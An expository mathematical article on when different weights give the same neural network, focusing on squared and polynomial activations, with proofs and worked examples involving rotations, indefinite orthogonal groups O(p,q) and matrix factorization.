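# Weight symmetries of neural networks with quadratic, polynomial and squared-ReLU activations

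## When two sets of weights give the same network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another using a large set of adjustable constants, its weights. Training picks one set of weights, but other sets, sometimes infinitely many, give the same output for every input. Changing from one of these sets to another is called a function-preserving change. Mathematicians have studied such changes since at least the early 1990s, when Sussmann, Kůrková and Kainen, and Fefferman worked on networks built from tanh, an S-shaped function (*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, 2026). Under known conditions, two tanh networks with the same function have the same weights, apart from the order of their units and some flipped signs (*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025).

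In networks with power activations, especially the square, equivalent weights can form continuous families in which the units mix with one another. This matters when people inspect weights to learn how a network works, because a feature of the weights that changes while the function stays fixed gives no information about the function. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to study when different weights produce the same network: interpretability and combining separately trained models.

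### The layer and its fiber

The smallest network that shows the problem has one hidden layer. It consists of m neurons, and neuron number i has an input weight vector w_i, as long as the input x, and an output weight vector a_i, as long as the output. The neuron takes the dot product w_i·x, applies a fixed function σ, the activation, and multiplies the result by a_i. The network adds up what its neurons contribute:

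f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x).

If the input weight vectors are the rows of a matrix W and the output weight vectors are the columns of a matrix U, the same formula is f(x) = Uσ(Wx), where σ acts on each entry of Wx separately. The entries of σ(Wx) are the hidden activations. With a single output, each a_i is a number and U is a single row. Most of what follows concerns the activation σ(z) = z^d for a whole number d ≥ 2, with the square as the running example. Many networks also add a constant, called a bias, to w_i·x before the activation, but we set biases aside for now.

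Take a network with two inputs and two squared neurons, with input vectors w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1) and output weights a₁ = a₂ = 1. It computes f(x) = x₁² + x₂². The fiber of f is the set of all choices of these input vectors and output weights that give the same f. Zhao and colleagues define it for any architecture as the set of all weights, within that fixed architecture, that produce a given function. The definition doesn't mention symmetry, and describing the set takes further work.

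Some fibers are large only because of coincidences in the weights. If two neurons have the same input vector w, for example, they contribute a₁σ(w·x) + a₂σ(w·x), and only the sum a₁ + a₂ affects the output, whatever σ is. Theorists exclude such cases by making statements about generic weights. A statement holds for generic weights if the weights that violate it form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability one. Usevich and colleagues call an architecture identifiable if, for generic weights, the fiber contains only the weights obtained by reordering and rescaling neurons. They call it finitely identifiable if the fiber may also contain other weights, but only finitely many up to reordering and rescaling.

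### Reordering and rescaling

Moving a neuron to another position in its layer, together with its input and output weights, does not change the function the network computes, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. This holds for every activation.

Rescaling depends on the activation. For σ(z) = z^d, multiplying the input weights by a nonzero number c multiplies the neuron's activation by c^d, because (c·w·x)^d = c^d(w·x)^d. Multiplying the output weights by c^(−d) undoes it:

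(a, w) → (c^(−d)·a, c·w).

A squared neuron with input weights w = (1, 2) and output weight a = 3 contributes 3(x₁ + 2x₂)². Scaling w by c = 2 and dividing a by c² = 4 gives w = (2, 4) and a = 3/4, which contribute the same polynomial. The length of w is therefore uninformative without a.

When the power d is even, rescaling by c = −1 turns the input vector w into −w and leaves the output weight a unchanged, so the function doesn't determine the sign of a squared neuron's input vector. No rescaling changes the sign of a, because c^(−d) is positive for even d. When d is odd, c = −1 flips the signs of both w and a.

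The trivial symmetries send (W, U) to (PDW, UD^(−d)P^T), where P is a permutation matrix that reorders the hidden neurons and D is an invertible diagonal matrix that rescales them. Usevich and colleagues write these symmetries out for networks of any depth, with biases. Since every hidden neuron has its own c, the fiber's dimension is at least the number of hidden neurons, according to *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (2024).

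Rescaling and reordering are mathematically trivial symmetries, but ignoring them can reduce accuracy in practice. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2024), in *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, built networks that take another network's weights as input and respect both symmetries. One test was to identify a handwritten digit using only the weights of a small network that encodes its image. Their design got 96.6 per cent right, against 91.4 per cent for the best earlier method, which respected only reordering. The two designs differ in other ways too, so rescaling may not account for the whole gap.

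### Which symmetries come from the activation

Reordering and rescaling have something in common. Each applies a matrix to Wx before the activation, and a second matrix after the activation can cancel the effect. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, turned this into a definition. The intertwiner group of σ, for a layer of m neurons, is the set of invertible m×m matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies

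σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z of length m.

For each such A, replacing W by AW and U by UB⁻¹ preserves the network's function, because UB⁻¹σ(AWx) = UB⁻¹Bσ(Wx) = Uσ(Wx). This holds for any U and W, so an intertwiner gives such a replacement for every network with that activation and number of neurons.

If σ(0) = 0 and σ(1) = 1, then B is A with σ applied to each entry. This follows from substituting the coordinate vectors (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on into the equation, which gives B one column at a time. Godfrey and colleagues worked out the group for several activations, three of which matter here. ReLU, the most familiar of them, replaces negative numbers with zero.

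| Activation | Intertwiners A | Matching B |
|---|---|---|
| identity, σ(z) = z | every invertible matrix | A |
| ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z) | a reordering times positive rescalings | A |
| power, σ(z) = z^d with d ≥ 2 | a reordering times nonzero rescalings | A with each entry raised to the power d |

The identity row describes a network without any nonlinearity, where neurons can mix freely. In the other two rows, neurons cannot mix. Godfrey and colleagues prove this for every activation that is neither constant nor linear and is differentiable except at finitely many points. They do so by differentiating both sides of the defining equation. These activations include squared ReLU, whose rescalings are positive like those of ReLU.

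For the square, a reader can check the entry with school algebra. Row i of the equation σ(Az) = Bσ(z) is

(A_i1·z₁ + … + A_im·z_m)² = B_i1·z₁² + … + B_im·z_m².

Expanding the left side gives the squares A_ij²·z_j², and a cross term 2·A_ij·A_ik·z_j·z_k for each pair of different positions j and k. The right side has no cross terms. Two polynomials that agree for every z have the same coefficients, so 2·A_ij·A_ik = 0 for every such pair, and no row of A can have two nonzero entries. Since A is invertible, no row is all zeros, so each row has exactly one nonzero entry. No two rows can have their nonzero entries in the same column, because the rows would be multiples of each other and A would not be invertible. So A is a reordering times a rescaling, and comparing the coefficients of z_j² gives B_ij = A_ij². For a higher power d, the same argument uses the coefficient of z_j^(d−1)·z_k, which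 is d·A_ij^(d−1)·A_ik.

### Rotating two neurons by 45 degrees

It would be natural to conclude that a squared network has no freedom beyond reordering and rescaling. The example x₁² + x₂² refutes this. Turn both input vectors by 45 degrees, to w₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and w₂ = (−1, 1)/√2, and leave the output weights at 1. The new network computes

½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₂ − x₁)² = x₁² + x₂²,

since the cross terms x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂ cancel. The output is the same for every input, yet neither of the new neurons is a rescaled copy of an old one. Nor is there anything special about 45 degrees. The sum x₁² + x₂² is the squared length of x, which no rotation alters, so any angle will do. The first neuron can point in any direction in the plane.

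The hidden activations, on the other hand, do change:

| Input x | Old hidden activations | New hidden activations | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 |

The last two rows show why the rotation is not in the intertwiner group. The old neurons output (1, 1) for both of the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), while the new neurons output (2, 0) for one and (0, 2) for the other. No function, and so no matrix B, can send (1, 1) to both (2, 0) and (0, 2).

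The proof about cross terms and the rotation are both correct, because they concern different conditions. An intertwiner must map the whole list of hidden activations to the new list, so that new output weights can make up for the change whatever the original output weights were. To be in the fiber, the new weights only need to give the same total with the output weights this network has. Here those weights are both 1, so the output depends only on the sum of the two activations. Under the rotation, the individual rows of σ(Az) = Bσ(z) fail, but their sum holds.

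The 45-degree rotation preserves the network's output only for some output weights. It fails if the network has a second output, x₁² − x₂², which uses the same two neurons with output weights 1 and −1. After the rotation, any combination of the new activations has the form α(x₁ + x₂)² + β(x₂ − x₁)², in which x₁² and x₂² always have equal coefficients, so no choice of α and β produces x₁² − x₂². Usevich and colleagues note that two squared neurons with two outputs allow only trivial symmetries whenever U is invertible and the rows of W are linearly independent. Both conditions hold here.

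When a network has a single output, its squared neurons can still be rotated if their output weights are unequal but have the same sign. In the network x₁² + 2x₂², for example, rescaling the second neuron to w₂ = (0, √2) makes both output weights 1, and the two neurons can then rotate as before. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single-output layer of squared neurons always has freedom of this kind. When the output weights have both signs, the indefinite orthogonal group O(p,q) replaces the rotations.

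There is a general reason why fibers can outgrow the intertwiner group. Suppose two networks with the same activation compute the same function. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of neurons that is zero for every input, and conversely any such vanishing sum is a recipe for exchanging some neurons for others. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, built a theory on this observation. Their simplest case is tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0, a relation between two neurons that amounts to a sign flip. A richer one involves the clipped ReLU, ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), for which ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1), so that two neurons can stand in for one. The rotation comes from a relation among four squares:

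x₁² + x₂² − ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₂ − x₁)² = 0.

The intertwiner group misses it because no neuron in the relation has a partner of its own.

Interpretability researchers usually study single neurons rather than mixtures of them. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the intertwiner group of ReLU might justify this habit, because it consists of exactly the matrices that permute the positive coordinate half-axes, one per neuron. They cite earlier evidence that single neurons match human concepts better than random mixtures do. In their own experiment, this advantage disappeared in image networks with no activation function at the point they examined. The suggestion is reasonable for ReLU but does not carry over to the square. The square's intertwiners also preserve the set of coordinate axes, yet the neurons in a single-output layer can be rotated without changing the network. Any such justification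 therefore has to consider the output weights as well as the activation's intertwiner group.

*Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) states that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries of generic networks with power activations of sufficiently large degree. Zhao and colleagues write that this is provably true for power activations, without the condition on degree. If their claim covers every power, it is false for the square activation with one output.

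### From weights to something readable

To find a layer's weight symmetries, we first write the layer as an object that the function determines. This is a symmetric matrix for one squared output, and a tensor, an array with more than two indices, for higher powers or several outputs. We then find and count the independent changes to W and U that leave this object unchanged. For x₁² + x₂², the two neurons have six weights between them, and a quadratic polynomial in two variables has three coefficients, for x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². That leaves three free directions, one rescaling for each neuron and one rotation.

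The next step is to normalize whatever a convention can fix. Setting both output weights to 1 fixes the two rescalings up to sign but leaves the rotation free. The function does not determine anything that is still free after this step, such as the direction of the first neuron in this example. The three coefficients 1, 0 and 1 are the same for every set of weights in the fiber, so they are properties of the function.

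## One output and squared neurons: the network is a symmetric matrix

A squared neuron with input weights w and output weight a contributes a(w·x)² to the output. Expanding the square gives one term a·w_j·w_k·x_j·x_k for every ordered pair of inputs j and k. These terms sum to x^T(a·ww^T)x, where ww^T is the matrix with w_j·w_k in row j and column k. For example, a neuron with a = 3 and w = (1, 2) contributes 3x₁² + 12x₁x₂ + 12x₂², and its matrix a·ww^T has the rows (3, 6) and (6, 12).

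In a layer with one output, these matrices add up:

f(x) = a₁(w₁·x)² + … + a_m(w_m·x)² = x^T M x, with M = a₁w₁w₁^T + … + a_m·w_m·w_m^T = W^T diag(a) W.

As before, the rows of W are the input weight vectors. The matrix diag(a) is the diagonal matrix of output weights. M is symmetric. A function x^T M x is called a quadratic form.

The function also determines M. Setting input j to 1 and the others to 0 gives the diagonal entry M_jj as the output. Setting only inputs j and k to 1 gives M_jj + M_kk + 2M_jk, which then gives M_jk. In the example, f(1, 0) = 3, f(0, 1) = 12 and f(1, 1) = 27, so the off-diagonal entry is (27 − 3 − 12)/2 = 6. With n inputs, n(n+1)/2 well-chosen examples are enough to determine M. Further examples give no more information about the weights, because two sets of weights compute the same function exactly when they have the same M. The fiber of a squared layer is the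 set of all ways to write M as W^T diag(a) W.

### Mixing neurons without changing the matrix

Rescaling can bring every output weight to +1 or −1: multiply w_i by √|a_i| and divide a_i by |a_i|. Neurons with a_i = 0 contribute nothing and can be dropped. After reordering so that the p positive neurons come before the q negative ones, the layer has the form

M = W^T S W,

where S is the diagonal matrix with p entries +1 followed by q entries −1.

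Replacing W by QW, for some m×m matrix Q, gives the new matrix W^T(Q^T S Q)W, which equals M whenever Q^T S Q = S. The matrices Q with this property form the indefinite orthogonal group O(p,q). Numerical analysts also call them pseudo-orthogonal or J-orthogonal, the term used in Higham (2003), *J-Orthogonal Matrices*. If all the output weights have the same sign, the condition becomes Q^T Q = I, and the group is the ordinary orthogonal group O(m) of rotations and reflections.

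Q multiplies W from the left, so each neuron's new input weight vector is a weighted sum of the old ones. The network's inputs don't change.

For Q = I + εX with small ε, the condition Q^T S Q = S becomes X^T S + S X = 0 to first order in ε, so SX is antisymmetric. An antisymmetric m × m matrix has one free entry for each pair of neurons, so the group has dimension m(m−1)/2, as Arjevani and colleagues report, regardless of how many neurons are positive. The signs determine the kind of transformation each free entry generates. If neurons i and j have the same sign, X_ij = −X_ji, which generates a rotation. If they have opposite signs, X_ij = X_ji, which generates a hyperbolic rotation.

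Strictly, a squared layer needs at least two neurons to have this extra freedom, though Arjevani and colleagues state that squared layers always have it. A single squared neuron has no other neuron to mix with, so its symmetry group is just {+1, −1}.

### Two neurons of equal sign

The 45-degree rotation for x₁² + x₂² belongs to a family with one member for every angle θ:

w₁ = (cos θ, sin θ), w₂ = (−sin θ, cos θ).

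In the output, the coefficients of x₁² and of x₂² are both cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and the cross terms cancel for every θ.

In this example the input vectors keep their lengths and stay perpendicular only because of the starting weights. For x₁² + 4x₂², with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 2), the same mixing gives w₁ = (cos θ, 2sin θ) and w₂ = (−sin θ, 2cos θ). At 45 degrees both vectors have length 1.58, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. So the function does not determine the lengths of the input vectors or the angles between them, even after all output weights have been set to 1.

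The input vectors cannot grow without limit here, because their squared lengths add up to the trace of M (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is 5 in this example for every θ.

### Two neurons of opposite sign

The function x₁² − x₂² has one positive and one negative neuron. Its fiber contains the family

w₁ = (cosh t, sinh t), w₂ = (sinh t, cosh t),

where t is any real number, cosh t = (e^t + e^(−t))/2 and sinh t = (e^t − e^(−t))/2. These functions satisfy cosh²t − sinh²t = 1, which does the work that cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 did for the rotation:

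(x₁cosh t + x₂sinh t)² − (x₁sinh t + x₂cosh t)² = (cosh²t − sinh²t)(x₁² − x₂²) = x₁² − x₂².

The cross terms are 2cosh t sinh t in both squares, and the subtraction removes them. Unlike an angle, t never returns to its starting point:

| t | Positive neuron | Negative neuron | Angle between them | Hidden activations at x = (1, 0) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° | 1 and 0 | 1 |
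| 1 | (1.54, 1.18) | (1.18, 1.54) | 15.4° | 2.38 and 1.38 | 1 |
| 3 | (10.07, 10.02) | (10.02, 10.07) | 0.28° | 101.36 and 100.36 | 1 |
| 5 | (74.21, 74.20) | (74.20, 74.21) | 0.005° | 5507.12 and 5506.12 | 1 |

The weights grow without limit while the function stays fixed. The trace of M now equals the squared lengths of the positive neurons minus those of the negative ones, so both sums can grow by the same amount without changing it. At t = 5 the two neurons are large and almost identical, although x₁ and x₂ contribute to the function separately and with opposite signs. The invariance also depends on exact arithmetic. At t = 10 both activations at x = (1, 0) are about 120 million, and a computer that keeps seven significant digits cannot resolve their difference of 1.

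An ordinary rotation of these two neurons by 45 degrees changes the function from x₁² − x₂² to 2x₁x₂. *Hypothesis Testing for Equality of Latent Positions in Random Graphs* (2021) notes that, in general, an orthogonal matrix belongs to O(p,q) only if it consists of two separate blocks, one mixing the p positive neurons and the other mixing the q negative ones.

The same difference appears in statistical models of random networks, such as social networks. In the generalised random dot product graph, each node has a hidden vector, and the signed product u^T S v of two nodes' vectors gives the probability of a link between them. *A statistical interpretation of spectral embedding* (2017) shows that the links determine the hidden vectors only up to O(p,q). If every sign is positive, these transformations preserve the distances between the vectors, and the ambiguity often does no harm. With mixed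 signs, they can change the distances, and the paper advises against using distance-based methods such as K-means on the estimated vectors. *On Two Distinct Sources of Nonidentifiability in Latent Position Random Graph Models* (2020) likewise describes the all-positive case as much better behaved, because its group is compact, which rules out the unbounded growth in the table.

The advice carries over to squared layers, but the columns of W, one for each input, take the place of the hidden vectors, because the entry M_jk is the signed product of columns j and k. In an all-positive layer, we can compare inputs by the distance between their columns. Distances between neurons, which are the rows of W, are unreliable in either case, as the example x₁² + 4x₂² showed.

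### Why nothing else is free

O(p,q) and the trivial symmetries move within the fiber. They reach all of it when W has full row rank, meaning that the m neurons' input weight vectors are linearly independent. This requires at least as many inputs as neurons, in which case generic weights have full row rank. The argument follows the appendix of Arjevani and colleagues and compares W with any other m-neuron network that has the same M. Let W′ be that network's input weights and S′ its signs, after the same scaling and reordering.

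Both networks must have the same number of positive neurons. Suppose the second network has p′ of them. The inputs for which all p′ positive neurons give w′_i·x = 0 form a space of dimension at least n − p′, and the output there is zero or negative. On the space spanned by the eigenvectors of M with positive eigenvalues, the output is positive except at x = 0. (An eigenvector is a direction that M only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor.) If M had more than p′ positive eigenvalues, the dimensions of the two spaces would add up to more than n, so the spaces would share a nonzero x, where the output would be both positive and not positive. So M has at most p′ positive eigenvalues and, by the same argument, at most as many negative ones as the second network has negative neurons. Since W has full row rank, M has m nonzero eigenvalues. The second network has only m neurons, so both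 counts must match exactly. The same is true of the first network, so S′ = S, and the shared counts (p, q) are the signature of M.

The weight vectors of the two networks also span the same space. Because M = W^T(SW), every column of M is a linear combination of the vectors w_i. Since M has rank m, its columns span the same space as the m vectors w_i. The same holds for the vectors w′_i. Each w′_i is therefore a linear combination of the w_i, so W′ = AW for some m×m matrix A.

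Substituting W′ = AW into W′^T S W′ = W^T S W gives W^T(A^T S A)W = W^T S W. Since W has full row rank, it has a right inverse R with WR = I. Multiplying the equation by R^T on the left and R on the right gives A^T S A = S, so A belongs to O(p,q). A is unique because W′ = AW implies A = W′R.

Every equivalent network of the same width can thus be obtained from the original by a rescaling, a reordering and one matrix from O(p,q). These operations overlap slightly, because O(p,q) already includes reorderings of neurons of equal sign and sign flips of input vectors.

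The proof also gives a test for single neurons. Suppose there are as many neurons as inputs and M is invertible. Then W M⁻¹ W^T = S, and comparing diagonal entries gives w^T M⁻¹ w = 1 for the weight vector w of every neuron with output weight +1. Conversely, any vector w that satisfies this equation can be the weight vector of such a neuron. The matrix M − ww^T sends the nonzero vector M⁻¹w to w − w = 0, so its rank is lower than that of M, and m − 1 neurons can represent it.

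For x₁² + x₂², every vector of length 1 passes the test. For x₁² − x₂², the vectors that pass are those with w₁² − w₂² = 1, where w₁ and w₂ are the entries of w. A positive neuron can therefore point in any direction less than 45 degrees from the x₁ axis, but in no other. If all eigenvalues of M are positive, then for every direction in the input space, some equivalent network has a neuron pointing that way.

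Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, recommend describing a squared network by M instead of its weights. In one experiment they trained a squared network, made equivalent copies by reordering and rescaling its neurons, and computed the curvature of the loss at each copy. The curvature with respect to the weights differed between copies, but the curvature with respect to M was numerically identical, because all the copies share one M. That result is valid, but their general theory counts only reordering and rescaling as symmetries and assumes that no other small change of the weights preserves the function. A squared layer with one output and two or more neurons never meets this assumption, because mixing its neurons also preserves the function.

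### How many separate pieces the fiber has

Some equivalent weights cannot reach each other by a gradual change that preserves the function throughout. Arjevani and colleagues count the connected pieces of the fiber, which depend only on the rank and signature of M and the number of neurons m:

| Rank of M | Signs of its nonzero eigenvalues | Connected pieces |
|---|---|---|
| greater than m | any | none, since no such network exists |
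| equal to m | all the same | 2 |
| equal to m | p positive, the rest negative | 4 times the number of ways to choose p neurons out of m |
| less than m | any | 1 |

The 2 comes from O(m), whose matrices have determinant +1 or −1, with no continuous path between the two kinds. In x₁² + x₂², rotating by 90 degrees turns w₁ into w₂ and w₂ into −w₁. Swapping the neurons without the minus sign has determinant −1, so no rotation can do it.

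For mixed signs, O(p,q) has four pieces, because the determinants of the positive and negative blocks of a matrix in O(p,q) each keep their sign along any continuous path. The other factor counts the ways to choose which neurons have positive output weights. These choices lie in separate pieces because an output weight would have to pass through zero to change sign, leaving m − 1 neurons to produce a matrix of rank m, which is impossible. The function x₁² − x₂² on two neurons therefore has 4 × 2 = 8 pieces. Either neuron can be the positive one, and each of the two input vectors can have either sign.

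A single spare neuron connects all the pieces of the fiber. For example, two neurons with a₁ = 1, w₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = 0 compute x₁². To turn w₁ into −w₁, we first move w₂ to (1, 0), which doesn't change the function because a₂ = 0. We then lower a₁ to 0 while raising a₂ to 1, keeping their sum at 1. Now that a₁ = 0, we can move w₁ to (−1, 0) and then shift the output weight back to neuron 1. Arjevani and colleagues use transfers like this to connect any two points of the fiber when the rank of M is below m. This condition always holds when the layer has more neurons than inputs.

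### A product of two linear functions is two squares

Some networks use hidden units that multiply two linear functions, (w·x)(v·x), in place of squares. A layer of such bilinear units is a squared layer in another form, because

(w·x)(v·x) = (½(w + v)·x)² − (½(w − v)·x)².

Each unit is the sum of a positive squared neuron with input vector s = ½(w + v) and a negative one with input vector d = ½(w − v).

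Multiplying w by e^t and v by e^(−t) obviously leaves the product unchanged. For the squared neurons, it means

½(e^t·w + e^(−t)·v) = cosh t · s + sinh t · d,

½(e^t·w − e^(−t)·v) = sinh t · s + cosh t · d.

This is the hyperbolic rotation. The family for x₁² − x₂² comes from the factorization (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), with w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1). In the table for that family, the two neurons seem to merge as they grow, but in the bilinear unit w only gets longer and v only gets shorter, and neither changes direction. The factors e^t and e^(−t) are the eigenvalues of the hyperbolic rotation matrix. They are an example of the general property, described in *What Is a Pseudo-Orthogonal Matrix?* (2021), that if λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix in O(p,q), so is 1/λ.

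A single unit is much easier to interpret in its bilinear form than as two squared neurons. A quadratic polynomial that splits into two linear factors does so in only one way, up to rescaling and swapping the factors. So the function determines the directions of w and v, but not those of the two squared neurons.

This advantage disappears as soon as there are two units. The function x₁² − x₂² + x₃² − x₄² equals both

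(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) + (x₃ + x₄)(x₃ − x₄) and (x₁ + x₄)(x₁ − x₄) + (x₃ + x₂)(x₃ − x₂),

and no factor on the left is a multiple of one on the right. Two bilinear units amount to four squared neurons with signature (2, 2). O(2,2) has dimension 6, and rescaling within each unit accounts for only 2 of these directions. The other 4 mix the units.

### Three ways to factor a matrix

Writing M as W^T S W is one version of an older problem, factoring a matrix of low rank into smaller ones. Suppose an n×k matrix of rank m is a product GH^T, where G and H have m columns each. Inserting any invertible m×m matrix A gives the same product, since

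GH^T = (GA)(A⁻¹H^T).

*A Riemannian geometry for low-rank matrix completion* (2012) describes this ambiguity for factors of full rank. The matrices that can be chosen freely form the group GL(m) of invertible m×m matrices, which has dimension m². A network without activations, f(x) = GH^T x, has the same ambiguity. For such networks, *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) finds that the equivalent weights reachable through GL(m) generically form a set of dimension m², unless the hidden neurons outnumber both the inputs and the outputs.

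A squared layer is the special case G = W^T and H^T = SW, where both factors come from the same weights. Inserting A changes the left factor to W^T A, so the new input weights are A^T W and the right factor must equal S(A^T W). But inserting A changes the right factor to A⁻¹SW. For W of full row rank, the two expressions agree exactly when A S A^T = S, which means that A^T belongs to O(p,q). Tying the factors together thus reduces the dimension of the symmetry group from m² to m(m−1)/2. When all the signs are positive, M = GG^T and only O(m) remains. Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Dynamics, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Positive Quadratic Networks*, proves directly that two factors of full rank give the same GG^T if and only if an orthogonal matrix relates them.

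| Factorization | Network | Free matrices | What every choice leaves fixed | Can the weights grow without limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG^T | squared neurons, all output weights +1 | O(m) | the product, its rank, and the absence of negative eigenvalues | no |
| GH^T | two layers, no activation | GL(m) | the product and its rank | yes |
| W^T S W | squared neurons of both signs | O(p,q) | the product, its rank and its signature | yes |

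Only symmetric matrices have a signature, since a rectangular matrix has no eigenvalues. In the factorization GH^T, G can grow without limit, because doubling G and halving H leaves the product unchanged. A convention can remove much of this freedom. For example, if the columns of G must be orthonormal, only orthogonal matrices keep them so. *Fixed-rank matrix factorizations and Riemannian low-rank optimization* (2012) lists factorizations without and with such a convention, whose symmetry groups for matrices of rank r are GL(r) and O(r) respectively.

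Results about matrix factorization therefore apply to squared networks. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (Li, Ma and Zhang, 2019) uses this link to study training when all output weights equal 1. Each training example gives one linear equation for the entries of M, because its output is the sum of all the products M_jk·x_j·x_k. Recovering a matrix from such equations is called matrix sensing. Even recovering M exactly determines the input weights only up to an arbitrary orthogonal matrix, and the loss is the same for every choice of that matrix. *Symmetry, Saddle Points, and Global Optimization Landscape of Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2016) shows how this symmetry produces infinitely many equivalent best solutions and infinitely many equivalent saddle points, where the slope of the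 loss is zero but some directions still lead downhill.

A layer of k bilinear units connects the GH^T row of the table with the W^T S W row. If the w_i are the rows of W and the v_i the rows of V, its output is x^T(W^T V)x. For any A in GL(k), replacing W with AW and V with (A⁻¹)^T V leaves W^T V unchanged. But the output depends only on the symmetric part of W^T V, the average of W^T V and its transpose, because the rest cancels. The full symmetry group is therefore larger than GL(k). It is O(k,k), which has dimension k(2k−1). GL(k) accounts for k² of these dimensions, and the remaining k(k−1) change W^T V but not its symmetric part. A single unit has none of these extra dimensions, so rescaling was its only continuous freedom. Two units have 2, which is why the two factorizations of x₁² − x₂² + x₃² − x₄² can have different matrices W^T V with the same symmetric part.

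## Checking whether more outputs or a higher degree fix the neurons

The neurons of a squared layer with one output can mix because the function determines only one matrix M. In a layer with K outputs, the same neurons have to produce K matrices at once. If a_ik is the weight from neuron i to output k, then output k is x^T M_k x with

M_k = a_1k·w₁w₁^T + … + a_mk·w_m·w_m^T = W^T D_k W,

where D_k is the diagonal matrix of the weights into output k. All K equations share the same W. Replacing W by QW while keeping the output weights preserves the function if Q^T D_k Q = D_k for every k.

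This is why adding x₁² − x₂² as a second output alongside x₁² + x₂² ruled out the 45-degree rotation. The only matrices Q that meet both conditions are sign flips.

### Only neurons with parallel output vectors can mix

More outputs do not always fix the neurons. If the second output is twice the first, M₂ = 2M₁ and the neurons can mix as before. If squared neurons have linearly independent input vectors and nonzero output vectors, they can mix only with neurons whose output vectors are parallel to their own, counting negative multiples as parallel. Each cluster of neurons with parallel output vectors has its own group O(p,q), and the only other freedom is to reorder and rescale neurons.

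We can rescale the neurons in a cluster so that every output vector is +b or −b for one vector b. Their combined output is then b·(±(w₁·x)² ± (w₂·x)² ± …), which is a single-output squared layer multiplied by a fixed vector. So any transformation in O(p,q) can mix the neurons without changing this output, where p neurons have output vector +b and q have −b.

The proof that nothing else can mix has four steps. It starts with any other network with m neurons, input weights W′ and output vectors a′_i that computes the same outputs.

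1. Any vector c of K numbers defines a combined output c₁f₁ + … + c_K·f_K. Its matrix is M(c) = W^T D(c) W, where D(c) is diagonal with the dot products c·a_i as entries. Choose a vector c⁰ for which none of these is zero. Almost every choice will do.
2. M(c⁰) has rank m, so the argument for one output gives W′ = AW for some invertible matrix A. Substituting this and cancelling W, as in that argument, gives A^T D′(c) A = D(c) for every c, where D′(c) has the entries c·a′_i.
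3. Multiplying the equation for c by the inverse of the equation for c⁰ gives D(c⁰)⁻¹D(c) = A⁻¹[D′(c⁰)⁻¹D′(c)]A. So A turns each eigenvector of the diagonal matrix on the left into an eigenvector of the one in square brackets, with the same eigenvalue.
4. The eigenvalues on the left are the ratios (c·a_i)/(c⁰·a_i). For almost every c, two neurons have equal ratios only if their output vectors are parallel. After a reordering, A therefore consists of separate blocks, one for each cluster, and within a block the equation A^T D′(c⁰) A = D(c⁰) is again the condition for O(p,q), up to rescaling.

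Three neurons with input vectors along the three coordinate axes and output vectors (1, 2), (2, 4) and (1, 0) give the outputs x₁² + 2x₂² + x₃² and 2x₁² + 4x₂². Neurons 1 and 2 can rotate into each other after a rescaling makes their output vectors equal, but neuron 3 stays fixed.

With one output, the output vectors are single numbers, which are always parallel, so all neurons form one cluster. With two or more outputs, generic output vectors are not parallel, so a generic layer with no more neurons than inputs is identifiable. Sparse layers can be an exception. For example, two neurons that both feed only the third output have parallel output vectors, however many outputs the layer has.

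The rule also applies to bilinear units. A unit (w·x)(v·x) with output vector b is a pair of squared neurons with output vectors b and −b, so these two neurons always belong to the same cluster. If no two units have parallel output vectors and all the vectors w and v are linearly independent, each cluster contains exactly one such pair and has the symmetry group O(1,1). The continuous part of this group only rescales w and v by reciprocal factors, so the function determines their directions even when the layer has several units.

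### Computing the neurons from two matrices

When the output vectors are not parallel, we can compute the neurons from the function. Take input vectors w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 1), with output vectors (1, 1) and (1, 2). The two outputs are x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)² and x₁² + 2(x₁ + x₂)², so, writing a matrix as a list of its rows,

M₁ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and M₂ = [[3, 2], [2, 2]].

Neither matrix alone is enough to find the neurons. The eigenvectors of M₁ point along (0.85, 0.53) and (−0.53, 0.85). They are perpendicular, as eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues must be, but the neurons are 45 degrees apart.

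The product of M₁⁻¹ and M₂ does reveal them:

M₁⁻¹M₂ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] · [[3, 2], [2, 2]] = [[1, 0], [1, 2]].

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, with eigenvectors (1, −1) and (0, 1). The matrix with these eigenvectors as columns is V = [[1, 0], [−1, 1]], and the rows of its inverse, V⁻¹ = [[1, 0], [1, 1]], are the two neurons.

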